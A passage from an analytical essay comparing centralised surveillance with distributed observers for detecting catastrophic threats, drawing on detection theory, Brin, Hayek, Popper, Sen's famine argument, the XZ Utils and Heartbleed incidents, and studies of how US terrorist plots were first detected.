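If an alarm requires two or three observers to agree, the weak observers miss fewer threats and raise fewer false alarms than the strong detector. But someone has to collect and count their reports, so observers who don't share reports can only use the rule that any one of them can trigger the alarm, which produces many false alarms.

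The example shows that a detector can be quite poor and still be very useful in a group. It isn't an argument against central command, because a government that owned ten independent detectors could get the same figures. No finite number of observers would reduce the misses to zero. The economist Sah (1991) makes this point about the Moore–Shannon theorem, which shows how to build a completely reliable system from unreliable components. The theorem requires infinitely many components, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

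The number of observers who should have to agree depends on how bad each kind of error is. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) use this trade-off to work out the best level of consensus for committees that accept or reject projects. The same method works for the ten observers. If one case in a million is a real threat, the any-one rule is better than requiring two only if a miss is at least 58 million times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring two is better than requiring three if a miss is at least about 390,000 times as bad.

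Those ratios are plausible when a miss might kill 8 billion people and a false alarm might only send an officer to the wrong door. The any-one rule is then easy to defend. It is indefensible if a false alarm could start a nuclear war, as one might have done in 1983, because the two errors are then about equally bad.

### A blind spot that everyone shares

All of those figures assume that the observers err independently. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of threats are of a kind that none of the ten observers can see. Under the any-one rule, the group now misses 5.01 per cent of threats. A hundred or even a million such observers would still miss 5 per cent.

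Adding one observer of a different kind helps much more, even if she is no better than the others on average, because she fails on different cases. If she misses 40 per cent of all threats, including 40 per cent of those in the blind spot, the group's misses fall to about 2 per cent.

Five per cent might be a fair estimate of the group's chance of missing a natural outbreak, because nobody plans such an outbreak to avoid detection. But a plotter who knows about the blind spot will plan his attack to fall within it, and the group's chance of missing him is then 100 per cent.

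A shared blind spot would also keep two systems that each miss one attempt in 1,000 from reaching Bostrom's standard of reliability together. If a tenth of each system's misses are attempts that the other also misses for the same reason, about one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. That is roughly 80 times the tolerable rate for 8,000 attempts.

Chamberland and Veeravalli consider independence a reasonable assumption when errors come from the limited accuracy of each sensor. It may fail when the sensors all suffer from the same outside noise, or when what they observe is random. Tsitsiklis adds that it fails when sensors are looking for an unknown signal. A new kind of plot is much like an unknown signal, and if it leaves few traces, it will be hard for every watcher to detect. Engineers have no general remedy for this, since finding the best rules for dependent observations is, in Viswanathan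 and Varshney's word, "intractable".

Tsitsiklis describes an early example from Tenney and Sandell that bears on how alike the watchers should be. Two sensors of the same kind each decide between two hypotheses. The penalty is 0 if both are right, 1 if one is wrong, and much larger if both are wrong. When that largest penalty is extreme, the sensors should use different thresholds, so that they usually disagree and at least one is usually right. Either sensor might look badly adjusted if judged alone. Someone who worries mainly about everybody missing the same catastrophe has a similar reason to want some watchers who are easily alarmed and others who are not.

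But no threshold can help a sensor that receives no signal, so watchers with a shared blind spot need different instruments, training or habits. The sealed software has a serious defect here, because if every watcher relies on the same program, they all miss whatever it misses, and adding more watchers doesn't help. A central agency can avoid this problem by setting up rival teams that use different methods, and independent observers can still have it if they all buy from the same supplier.

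### Clues too weak to report

Sometimes no observer misses anything, but each sees too little to justify an alarm. Suppose the chance that a person is preparing a catastrophic attack is one in a million. Ten people each hold one clue about him, and each clue is three times as likely to appear if the threat is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule for combining evidence, each independent clue triples the odds that the threat is real.

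After one clue, the chance that the suspect is guilty is about 3 in a million, which is too low to justify calling the police. After all ten, the odds have grown by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the chance is 5.6 per cent. The odds are still about 17 to 1 that he is innocent, but someone should certainly visit him.

Bostrom mentions that frightened states without universal monitoring might take the extreme measure of locking up anyone whom unreliable indicators gave a greater than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. In this example, the suspect would still be free after eight clues (0.65 per cent) and would go to prison after the ninth (1.9 per cent).

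This happens only if somebody collects the clues. Blum's *Sensor Networking for Detection* describes a popular way to save energy in sensor networks, in which each sensor transmits only if its evidence is extreme enough. The network sends fewer messages but makes more errors. People who call the authorities only when they are fairly sure follow much the same rule, and in this example none of the ten would call.

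Splitting the clues between several poolers makes a threat harder to detect. If two poolers hold five clues each and never share them, each puts the chance at about 0.024 per cent, and probably neither acts. If they share their clues, both arrive at 5.6 per cent, and each can check the other's reasoning.

The example assumes that all ten clues turn up, which may be unlikely even in a real plot. If each clue appears in 90 per cent of real plots and 30 per cent of innocent cases, all ten appear in about 35 per cent of real plots. If each appears in 30 per cent of real plots and 10 per cent of innocent cases, each clue is still three times as common in real plots, but all ten appear in only about six real plots in a million. Pooling therefore works best with clues that real plots almost always leave.

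Independence matters here too. If the ten clues are ten people repeating one rumour, the true chance is still about 3 in a million, but anyone who pools them as independent will report 5.6 per cent. The pooler must therefore know where each clue came from as well as how strong it is. A centre with all the raw data could trace the rumour to its source, but one that received only a number from each observer could not. This is an argument for centralising, and it means that pooled reports should carry more detail than the theory of independent sensors requires.

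### Eight million suspects

Suppose a system screens all 8 billion people, of whom 8,000 are plotters, as in Bostrom's estimate. If the system flags 99 per cent of plotters and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it flags 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for each plotter.

The system would have to reduce false alarms to about 1 in 10,000 people to reach the ratio of 100 to 1 that Bostrom thought a frightened public might accept. That is the rate for one round of screening, so a system that repeated the screening every day, with new errors each time, would flag 800,000 innocent people a day.

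If there are fewer plotters, the ratio of innocent suspects to plotters gets worse. With ten plotters instead of 8,000, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 80,000 innocent suspects for each plotter. To return to 100 to 1, the system could wrongly flag only about 1 person in 8 million. So assuming that very few people want to destroy the world isn't enough to defend the Panopticon, because it makes the required miss rate easier to achieve but the false alarms much harder to justify.

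Low base rates are a problem for any arrangement, including many watchers. If ten observers of the kind described earlier watched each person, and any one of them could raise the alarm, they would accuse about 765 million innocent people. If three had to agree, they would accuse about 910,000, or 115 for every plotter they caught. That is close to Bostrom's ratio, even though each observer is mediocre.

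A second check can also help a great deal. If it is independent of the first and equally accurate, it clears all but about 8,000 of the 8 million innocent suspects and still flags 7,841 plotters. It misses another 79 plotters, but the ratio of innocent suspects to plotters falls from 1,000 to 1 to about 1 to 1. If both checks flag a man because he keeps chemicals in his shed, however, the second adds no information. An office reviewing its own suspicions may find it hard to provide an independent check.

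### Who may act

When someone can act on an alarm, the errors become more serious. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two opposite ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects or accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at each level, whereas in a polyarchy any one of several decision-makers can go ahead alone. A hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects, and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

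In their earlier working paper of the same name, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged that the conditions under which polyarchies do better "appear to be more plausible". That conclusion is about economic projects. It doesn't necessarily apply to armed raids, because a state that bombs a harmless laboratory kills people, while an investor who backs a bad company mostly loses money.

The same arithmetic applies to decisions to act. Suppose five people can each act against a suspected threat. Each wrongly decides to act in 10 per cent of harmless cases and wrongly decides not to act in 10 per cent of real ones. Their errors are independent.

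| Who must agree | Acts on a false alarm | Fails to act on a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

When any one of the watchers can act alone, there is a 41 per cent chance that somebody acts wrongly in a harmless case. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem, which it calls the unilateralist's curse, is general. Even if everyone involved wants only the common good, an initiative goes ahead more often than it should when each person acts on her own judgement, because it takes only one person who overestimates its value. The paper proposes a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone.

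A pyramid has the opposite problem. If a warning must pass through five levels, and each wrongly stops 10 per cent of the real warnings it receives, 41 per cent of real warnings never reach the top. This filtering protects the person at the top from false warnings, but it is a poor way to detect a threat that could kill everyone, because the one real warning may be among those lost.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the principle of conformity, disputes that unilateral action is generally harmful and notes that the principle's three authors concede that the historical record does not support it. Whether acting alone is harmful depends partly on what the person does. If a scientist acts alone in publishing a warning that others can check, a mistake mostly wastes their time. But if her warning explains how to build the weapon, she can't take it back. So it makes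 sense to let anyone raise an alarm, and to let people on the spot take steps that are easy to undo, such as closing a laboratory for a day, but to require much wider agreement for an air strike.

But requiring agreement takes time, and it protects only against errors that people make separately. If all five trust the same faulty radar, a vote won't correct the error.

Sah and Stiglitz also studied what happens when a central authority chooses its own subordinates, which bears on the assumption of a sound judge. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), they find that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. A very capable person at the top makes good appointments throughout the organisation, and an incapable one presumably makes bad ones. Good periods might make up for bad ones in a company that aims to make a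 profit, but they can't make up for a period in which somebody releases a pathogen that kills everyone.

### Liars among the watchers

The classical models assume that every sensor applies the rule its designer chose, so their basic results do not cover dishonest sensors. Viswanathan and Varshney do, however, list robustness against "jammers, and other external threats" among the issues that designers must address. The example of the ten observers can show roughly what dishonest sensors would do.

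Suppose that plotters have recruited two of the ten watchers, and that it takes three to raise an alarm. If the two recruits stay silent about a real threat, the group's misses rise from 1.2 to 5 per cent, which is no better than the central detector. If they instead accuse innocent people, a single mistaken accusation by an honest watcher is enough to raise the alarm, and false alarms rise from 0.011 to 7.7 per cent, nearly 700 times as many. With a third recruit, the plotters can have anyone investigated.

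Raising the number who must agree protects innocent people but also helps the plotters. If five must agree and the two recruits stay silent, the group misses about 41 per cent of real threats. No voting rule solves both problems when the honest observers are this weak.

A pooler could record who has been right and trust people accordingly. That should work fairly well against false accusers, because investigators will repeatedly find that the people accused are innocent. It will work badly against recruits who stay silent, because real threats are so rare that for years a recruit who would never report one looks just like an honest person who has had nothing to report.

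Weak clues are even easier to forge. If one liar can pose as ten independent witnesses, he can raise an innocent person's apparent chance of being a plotter from one in a million to 5.6 per cent. If he does this to 10,000 people, the real plotter becomes one suspect among 10,001, and the investigators may run out of time. Anonymous reporting makes it easier to pose as many witnesses, but it may also be the only way to persuade a frightened colleague to speak.

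A single centre has the advantage of fewer people to vet. But an official who controls its judgements can suppress every report about a plot, however many honest people sent them. Under the any-one rule, a plotter facing ten unconnected observers must recruit all ten to silence them, and each approach risks alerting someone who will report it.

### Conditions that favour each arrangement

A single centre with the raw data does best against a familiar kind of threat whose signs its own instruments can record. It also has an advantage when reports overlap so much that somebody must trace each one to its source. But it needs competent and honest people in charge for as long as the danger lasts, which could be a very long time.

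Many observers do better than a central monitor when the important signs are visible mainly to people nearby and the observers differ enough to miss different things. They still need someone to pool their reports, because otherwise they must either raise many false alarms or leave every weak clue unreported. Several people or organizations can do the pooling if they exchange reports and record where each one came from.

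Deciding how to act on a threat is separate from deciding how to detect it. One person should be able to act if delay would be fatal and mistakes would do little harm, but a mistake that could itself kill millions is a good reason to require agreement. Central command can prevent people from acting alone, but so can a rule that several independent bodies must consent.

The mathematics therefore does not support the claim that only central control can detect a threat to everyone. A perfect centre with all the data would do at least as well as anyone else, but that does not mean that other arrangements must fail. They depend heavily on the watchers' errors being independent, and no calculation can establish whether a particular group of neighbours, scientists or officials would miss different things.

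## Reciprocal accountability as a way of finding errors

Brin's case for many watchers begins with the fact that people are poor at seeing their own mistakes and fairly good at seeing other people's. A ruler and his critics therefore miss different things, and together they detect errors better than a ruler and his deputies. Brin made this argument in *The Transparent Society* (1998), a book about cameras, secrecy and privacy. He prefers an order in which people hold one another to account, which he calls reciprocal accountability.

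### Brin's argument in steps

The economist Arnold Kling went back to the book in 2013, after the press revealed an American programme for tapping electronic communications. His Econlib article quotes the book's main passages, which form a four-step argument.

1. No ruler can spot every error, least of all his own.
2. Criticism threatens the people at the top of a pyramid, so they suppress it when they can.
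3. Criticism is the best antidote to error that anyone knows.
4. So a society does best if its leaders can neither suppress criticism nor evade it.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second tends to hold, but some rulers pay auditors to find fault with them. The third holds only if someone who can correct the error is listening.

There is a larger gap between the conclusion and "small kills all". The four steps are about leaders who make mistakes, whereas a group preparing a plague is acting deliberately. To catch such a group, citizens must inspect one another as well as their governments. Christine Peterson, then executive director of the Foresight Institute, drew this consequence in *Nowhere to Hide?*, Reason's review of the book. She argued that after Aum Shinrikyo used sarin nerve gas in Japan, flying over enemy countries to look for weapons plants was no longer enough, because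 neighbours who say they have a start-up in their garage could be doing something else there.

Brin does not want to blind the state. Kling adapts a table from the book that shows the options.

| | The government can watch | The government cannot watch |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can watch | Transparent society | Unstable government |
| Citizens cannot watch | Oppression | Privacy utopia |

Brin wants the top left. He thinks the bottom right is impossible to enforce, and that a weak, blind government is likely to give way to a dictator as soon as there is an emergency. So he and the defenders of the pyramid can agree that a central agency may own sensors. They disagree about whether outsiders may watch the agency, see its evidence and raise an alarm without its approval.

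Sousveillance means watching the powerful from below. A reader comment signed by Brin, under Techdirt's *Transparency Isn't A Substitute For Privacy* (2008), describes it as looking back at the watchers. He admits that citizens do this imperfectly, but hopes they will do it enough to keep elites careful.

In *DAVID BRIN's transparency page*, Brin compares citizens to the cells of an immune system. He argues that the future holds so many ways to fail that a society can avoid the fatal ones only by letting millions of people hunt for every possible mistake, and that even those who turn out to be wrong do some good. But immune systems also attack healthy tissue, sometimes fatally. Mistakenly accusing a ministry may well be useful, since it makes the ministry explain itself, but mistakenly accusing a private citizen of mass murder is much harder to welcome.

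According to Foresight Institute's summary of his seminar, Brin has also claimed that "90% of our error detection systems are flat and reciprocal". The number is probably best read as a figure of speech, because the summary gives no measurement and it isn't obvious what anyone would count. If each restaurant customer who sends back bad food counts as a system, a country may have a million of those and only one missile-warning network. Even if the figure were right, the other 10 per cent of systems might catch most of the errors that matter.

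Brin's examples are better evidence than his percentage. *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, his reply to a critic, cites markets, science and democracy, which he thinks do well in proportion to how much consumers, scientists and voters know. Each also has a way to settle arguments, such as a lost sale, a failed replication or an election, and it is not obvious that many watchers without one would do as well.

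### Hayek on scattered knowledge, Popper on criticism

Brin's first step has a long history in economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asks how a society can use facts that no single mind possesses. He grants that a panel of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but argues that everybody has some knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is idle. A central board can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters.

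The fact that a freezer holds less than its inventory lists is knowledge of this kind. Hayek therefore gives a good reason to expect that an office working from summaries will miss things. His concession about experts also matters, because recognising a dangerous DNA sequence takes scientific knowledge, and a few specialists will do it better than a whole town.

Hayek also accepts that the person on the spot needs information from elsewhere, which prices supply in an economy. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. Nothing similar exists for catastrophic threats. Nobody earns money by passing on a suspicion, and an investigator, unlike a tin user, has to know what caused the signal. So Hayek's argument supports distributed sensing, but it offers little reason to think we can do without pooling information.

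The philosopher Karl Popper held that no number of favourable observations can prove a general theory, but a single contrary one can refute it. He concluded that knowledge grows when people propose bold guesses and then try hard to find what is wrong with them. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he applied this idea to politics. He replaced the question of who should rule with the question of how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage. He preferred small reforms because a government that remakes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result.

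Popper's argument would apply even to a ruler who knew every fact his subjects knew. Such a ruler could still draw the wrong conclusion, and would need somebody who was free to tell him so. This matters for detection theory, whose perfect centre judges well only by assumption. Brin makes a similar point by quoting the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said that "the only way to avoid error is to detect it". Oppenheimer had accepted some secrecy himself, as director of the secret laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

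### Famine and the free press

The best-known test of the argument is the economist Amartya Sen's claim, in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and elsewhere, that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. His first reason is that a government that has to face newspapers and voters has a strong motive to prevent famine. His second, the only one about detection, is that the government learns from newspapers what is happening in distant districts.

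China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was an attempt to collectivise farming and industrialise quickly. Local officials competed to report record harvests, because their superiors rewarded high figures and punished doubters. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but later accepted a figure of about 200 million. Since the state set its share according to the reported harvest, it took grain that villagers needed to eat. Sen writes that at the height of the famine, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959 and Mao dismissed him, which deterred others from speaking out. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, but 30 million is a common one.

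Every hungry villager knew there was no food, but the reports became false as officials passed them up. If five levels of officials each exaggerated by a little over 13 per cent, a harvest of 200 million tonnes would reach the top as 375 million, without any one official having to tell an outrageous lie. In a 1962 speech that Sen quotes, Mao himself said that without democracy the leadership would not understand what was happening below.

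This is strong evidence for Brin's first two steps, with some qualifications. Historians disagree about how much the leaders knew by 1959, and if the leaders knew enough and kept taking grain, better reports alone would not have saved the villagers. Democracies also tend to be richer than dictatorships, though India was very poor when it became a democracy.

But in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused in total. Indian newspapers would have made a scandal of a famine, but they paid much less attention to steady undernourishment. A free press is good at noticing sudden, visible suffering, so it may miss the early signs of a plot, which are quiet and dull and have not yet hurt anyone.

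### XZ Utils and Heartbleed

Open-source software is a closer test, because anyone can read the code and some people try to hide things in it. Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of its maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that let whoever held a secret key take over a computer through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely.

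About five weeks later an engineer at Microsoft exposed it. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports noticing that SSH logins were using a lot of processing power on a test version of Linux, and that a memory-checking tool was giving errors. With the backdoor installed, a failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. He traced the delay to the backdoor, though he says he is not a security researcher. The attacker had put one part of the backdoor's code only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository, and most of the code in scrambled files that looked like test data. Some of the attacker's tricks also hid the slowdown when an investigator ran the program in the usual ways.

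Much of this supports Brin. Nobody had assigned Freund to look. He had local knowledge of roughly how long a login should take on his own machine. Because the code was open, he could trace the delay to its source, and other volunteers quickly analyzed the backdoor and wrote a test for it. Linux distributors returned to older versions within hours, before the compromised ones had spread widely.

But openness had also let the attacker in, and people who read only the public repository all missed the same part of the attack. If the backdoor had run faster and caused no errors, Freund would have had no reason to investigate. No one knows how many backdoors remain unnoticed, so this one success shows that such detection is possible but is very little evidence of how often it fails.

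Heartbleed was an honest mistake in OpenSSL, a library that websites use for encryption. A visitor could send a server a short message, claim it was long, and get back the message plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords. A volunteer wrote the faulty code and one of the project's core developers approved it. OpenSSL released it in March 2012, and the flaw remained for two years, by which time about half a million secure servers were vulnerable. Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* points out that thousands of large companies used the software for free and none took the time to review it. Neel Mehta of Google reported the flaw on 1 April 2014, and a Finnish company found it independently two days later.

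The backdoor in XZ slowed a machine down, but Heartbleed had no symptom that an ordinary user could notice. Open code lets people look but doesn't give them a reason to, and a larger group may be less likely to check it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a group in which everyone suffers unless at least one member does a job. Suppose the burden of checking the code is a tenth of the harm each person would suffer if nobody checked. If everyone decides separately and selfishly, the equilibrium chance that nobody checks is 1 per cent with two people, 7.7 per cent with ten and nearly 10 per cent with a thousand. The ten weak observers in the earlier calculation did well partly because all ten were always looking.

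The obvious solution is to pay particular people to look for flaws. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Afterward, the Linux Foundation set up a fund for software that the internet depends on, and Google created a team to hunt for undiscovered flaws. This partly supports the case for central monitoring, since some of the watchers must be professionals, but they need not all work for the same employer. The solution was incomplete, because ten years later XZ Utils still depended on unpaid volunteers.

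### When an alarm teaches the attacker

Heartbleed also illustrates the complaint that openness spreads dangerous knowledge. The day after the announcement, someone used the flaw to steal 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Within about a week, hackers had used it to break into an American hospital chain, from which they stole 4.5 million patients' records. More than 300,000 public servers were still vulnerable in June.

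Yet neither discovery was fully open from the start. Mehta told OpenSSL's developers six days before the public heard, and Freund first told Debian, the distributor of his version of Linux, and a mailing list for distributors. Both told the people who could fix the problem before telling everyone, which works well when a fix takes days. But a vaccine takes months at best, and a hostile reader could use the pathogen's recipe in the meantime.

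The reply therefore works only where an observer can raise the alarm without revealing how to make the threat. A technician can report that a colleague is growing something unauthorised without teaching anyone how to grow it. The reply fails for Bostrom's bomb made of glass, because any description of what to look for would also explain how to build the bomb.

### Unequal power

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) argues against the idea that being watched is acceptable if one can watch back. In his example, a police officer who demands identification can search databases and put the person on a watch list, whereas the person gains almost nothing by learning the officer's name. Schneier suggests thinking of power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the citizen's exponent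 is 1 and the officer's is 3. Two units of information are then worth 2 to the citizen and 8 to the officer. If both learn twice as much, the values become 4 and 64, so equal disclosure widens the gap.

Brin answers that secrecy lets elites exploit such disparities even more. He would set elites against one another (regulators against companies, unions against managers) and let citizens pool their influence in campaigning organisations. He also claims, surely too strongly, that judges throw the case out "every time" police arrest somebody for recording them.

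The two agree on more than their tone suggests. Schneier wants cameras trained on police and lawmakers, and he cites Erik Crespo, a teenager who secretly recorded his interrogation about a shooting. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective was charged with perjury. The recording mattered because a court outside the detective's control was willing to hear it. Where the same people run the police, the courts and the newspapers, a citizen with a recorder can detect abuse but can do nothing with the evidence.

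### The hidden loner and the nosy neighbour

Citizens can inspect officials fairly easily, because officials have known offices, budgets and duties. A biologist working alone in a rented house has none of these. Brin can reply that under reciprocal accountability citizens also watch one another, and that neighbours, suppliers and colleagues can notice what no journalist would.

However, Brin's answer to another objection makes it harder to find errors this way. He accepts that people may become afraid to be different if everybody watches everybody. In Foresight Institute's summary, he warns that a society that had tamed its elites could still end up with a 51 per cent majority that openly votes to suppress the other 49. He hopes culture will prevent this, if people come to dislike nosiness more than any other behaviour. He points to restaurants, where diners could easily listen to the next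 table but mostly don't, because the other diners would catch them and think less of them.

That norm protects two plotters at the next table as much as two lovers. A society could perhaps respect people's privacy in how they live but still check closely who keeps pathogens, and leave the questions to suppliers and laboratory managers, whose job it is to ask them. This would help with a plotter who orders equipment or works in a laboratory, but less with the rented house, because a neighbour often can't tell whether a secret is harmless or dangerous without prying.

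If the norm fails, people lose more than privacy. People who are afraid to seem odd grow more alike, and observers who think alike are more likely to share blind spots. Inspections would also expose many offences that have nothing to do with mass murder. Peterson, Reason's reviewer, told a law-abiding friend that he was a felon in California because he owned a decorated walking stick with a small sword inside. By her account, Brin expects everyone's guilt to become so visible that the authorities can't prosecute, and that they will eventually reform the laws. She replied that in the meantime people have to live under laws that the authorities enforce unevenly.

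### Errors nobody survives

Popper remarked in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that scientists let their false theories die in their place, whereas an animal with a false belief dies along with it. "Small kills all" would put everyone in the animal's position. People survived the Great Leap famine, Heartbleed and XZ, and could change what they did next. If the first successful plot kills everyone, nobody will be left to criticise whoever missed it. A long record of survival is little comfort, because anyone alive to consult it would find no extinction in it, however large the risk had been.

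This is a serious problem for Brin, whose best examples come from markets, science and elections, where failures are frequent and mostly small. It is also a problem for the central monitor, because the officers of Bostrom's Panopticon could not learn from a fatal miss any more than the neighbours could. They would have to rely on theory to get the design right, and outside critics are useful for finding flaws in a theory.

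Brin's side can reply that a catastrophe usually comes at the end of a series of steps, and that the earlier ones are survivable. A plotter has to acquire materials, practise and perhaps fail several times, and others can see some of this and learn from it. In the XZ near miss, for example, the attacker had completed nearly every step when Freund interrupted the last.

Warning is more likely when an attack is hard and failed attempts are easy to notice. Suppose an attack takes four steps, and people keep trying until somebody succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and others notice each failure with probability *v*, the chance that the catastrophe comes before anyone notices a failure is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*v*). The table uses invented values.

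| Chance that each of the four steps works | Others notice every failure | Others notice half | Others notice one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 6% | 12% | 87% |
| 9 in 10 | 66% | 79% | 99.5% |

Even inattentive observers almost certainly get a warning first when the attack is very hard, but even perfect observers probably don't when it is easy. The reply is sound for weapons that demand rare skill, but it weakens as the technology gets cheaper, which is the trend that worries people about "small kills all". The table also assumes that plotters never improve, but they too can study published accounts of failed attempts, and each failure may make the next attempt more likely to work.

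A warning is also useful only if it resembles the danger. When an ordinary virus leaks from a laboratory, people learn about faulty seals and unreported accidents, and those lessons also apply to a worse virus. But they learn little about someone who would release one deliberately.

Some disasters would give no warning. On Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand, the chemist who makes the first strong spark has no failed fires to learn from and no reason to hide what she is doing. The planet's only protection is for people to criticise the idea before anyone tries it. Physicists did this during the Second World War, when they calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. But such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had assumed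 that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Both groups worked in secret, and few people could check their work. More critics might have caught the second mistake, but they would have had to learn how to build a hydrogen bomb.

When a danger is already known, people can also test safeguards by staging a failure. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier, which posted it to a house in London. He exposed a gap in the supplier's checks without infecting anyone, and no authority had asked him to look. Such a test can reveal only the gaps that somebody has thought to try.

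## Who detected terrorist plots and secret weapons programmes

Real plots are a harder test than staged ones. Researchers have reviewed terrorist plots against American targets to find out who first noticed each one, and how.

### The first clue

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examines 86 plots from 1999 to 2009 in which the plotters meant to kill people or destroy critical infrastructure. They carried out 18, and the authorities foiled the other 68. The table shows who supplied the first clue to each foiled plot.

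| Source of the first clue | Foiled plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law enforcement | 20 | 29% |
| Members of the public | 20 | 29% |
| State and local police | 15 | 22% |
| Intelligence agencies | 13 | 19% |

In 12 cases, a member of the public who knew about the plot reported it. In another 12, a plotter tried to recruit someone who turned out to be an undercover agent or an informant. Police discovered six more plots while investigating ordinary offences such as parole violations. Only one plot was first detected because someone was scouting a target, although officials pay a lot of attention to this. None was first detected through stockpiles of weapons or explosives, even though most attacks require them.

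Plotters' conversations gave them away far more often than their supplies did. A lone biologist would be harder to catch, because he or she need not talk to anybody. Nearly 30 per cent of the plots by individuals ended in an attack, compared with 16 per cent of those by groups.

The figures support distributed sensing, but they don't show that a country can do without central agencies, since federal agents supplied as many first clues as the public did. The official part of the American system is itself fairly distributed, though, with more than 17,000 separate law-enforcement agencies.

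The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted who stopped each plot, whereas Strom and colleagues counted who first noticed it. Heritage credits intelligence and law enforcement with thwarting 47 of 50 Islamist-inspired plots since September 2001, and luck or the public with only three. This seems to contradict Strom and colleagues' results, but the two counts can both be right if many different people notice plots and a few agencies stop them. For example, if a father reports his son and the FBI arrests the son, Strom and colleagues would credit the father and Heritage would credit the FBI.

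The public's share was higher in a newer and larger collection of cases. RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* describes 640 American cases from 1995 to 2020. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Protecting Against Mass Attacks* (2023), reports from the public prevented almost two-thirds of the foiled plots among them. The collection includes planned attacks on schools and workplaces, where classmates and colleagues are well placed to hear a threat. That probably explains part of the difference from the 29 per cent for terrorist plots.

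### What the counts leave out

Counts from public sources probably understate the share of detections made by spies, as opposed to the police and the public, because intelligence successes get less publicity than failures, according to a Belfer Center policy brief. Even plots on the public record are easy to overlook. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 failed or foiled plots against American targets over 25 years, and observes that most such plots get much less attention than successful attacks.

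Strom and colleagues accept that they probably undercounted the plots that intelligence agencies detected. But to have supplied half of all first clues, the agencies would need to have detected another 42 plots that never became public, more than three times the 13 on record. That isn't impossible over 11 years, particularly if many of the plots were abroad, but it is a large number of successes to keep secret.

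The study also left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, partly because investigators give such attacks a lower priority. The authorities had foiled none of them. Including them would cut the share of plots foiled from about 80 per cent to about 31 per cent. Foiled arsons may not make the news, so the true share could be higher. Still, small groups seem able to keep their plans secret quite well when investigators aren't looking hard for them.

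A more serious limitation is that the plots were small in scale. Only seven of the 86 involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, found none in 175 jihadist cases after September 2001. Most plotters wanted to shoot people or set off a bomb, and many carelessly asked an undercover agent for help. A group able to make a weapon that could kill everyone would have to be more competent, and would probably be more careful about whom it trusted. It might also need more time and more people, which would give others more chances to notice.

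### Bulk telephone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran perhaps the closest thing to a trial of central monitoring. It collected the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies and kept them in one database for five years. The records showed which numbers had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

Once an official had approved a suspicious number, an analyst could look up every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, and then go one step further. If each telephone had been in contact with 100 others, with no overlap, one search would reach about a million telephones. The programme was secret until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it in 2013. The NSA's director then told Congress that the agency's surveillance programmes had helped prevent more than 50 possible terrorist events.

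New America's *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* checked such claims against the cases of 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism since September 2001. It found that the telephone records helped start at most 1.8 per cent of the cases (four people). Surveillance of foreigners abroad played a role in 4.4 per cent. Informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence operations started most of the rest. In the one case the government used to justify the telephone programme, a San Diego cab driver had sent $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. After the NSA linked his number to Somalia, the FBI waited two months before investigating him.

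A post on Lawfare, a website about national-security law, calls the report "fatally flawed". Public court records are a poor source of information about secret methods, and in 28 per cent of the cases they did not show what had started the investigation. Even if the telephone records had started all of those investigations, their share would rise only to about 29 per cent.

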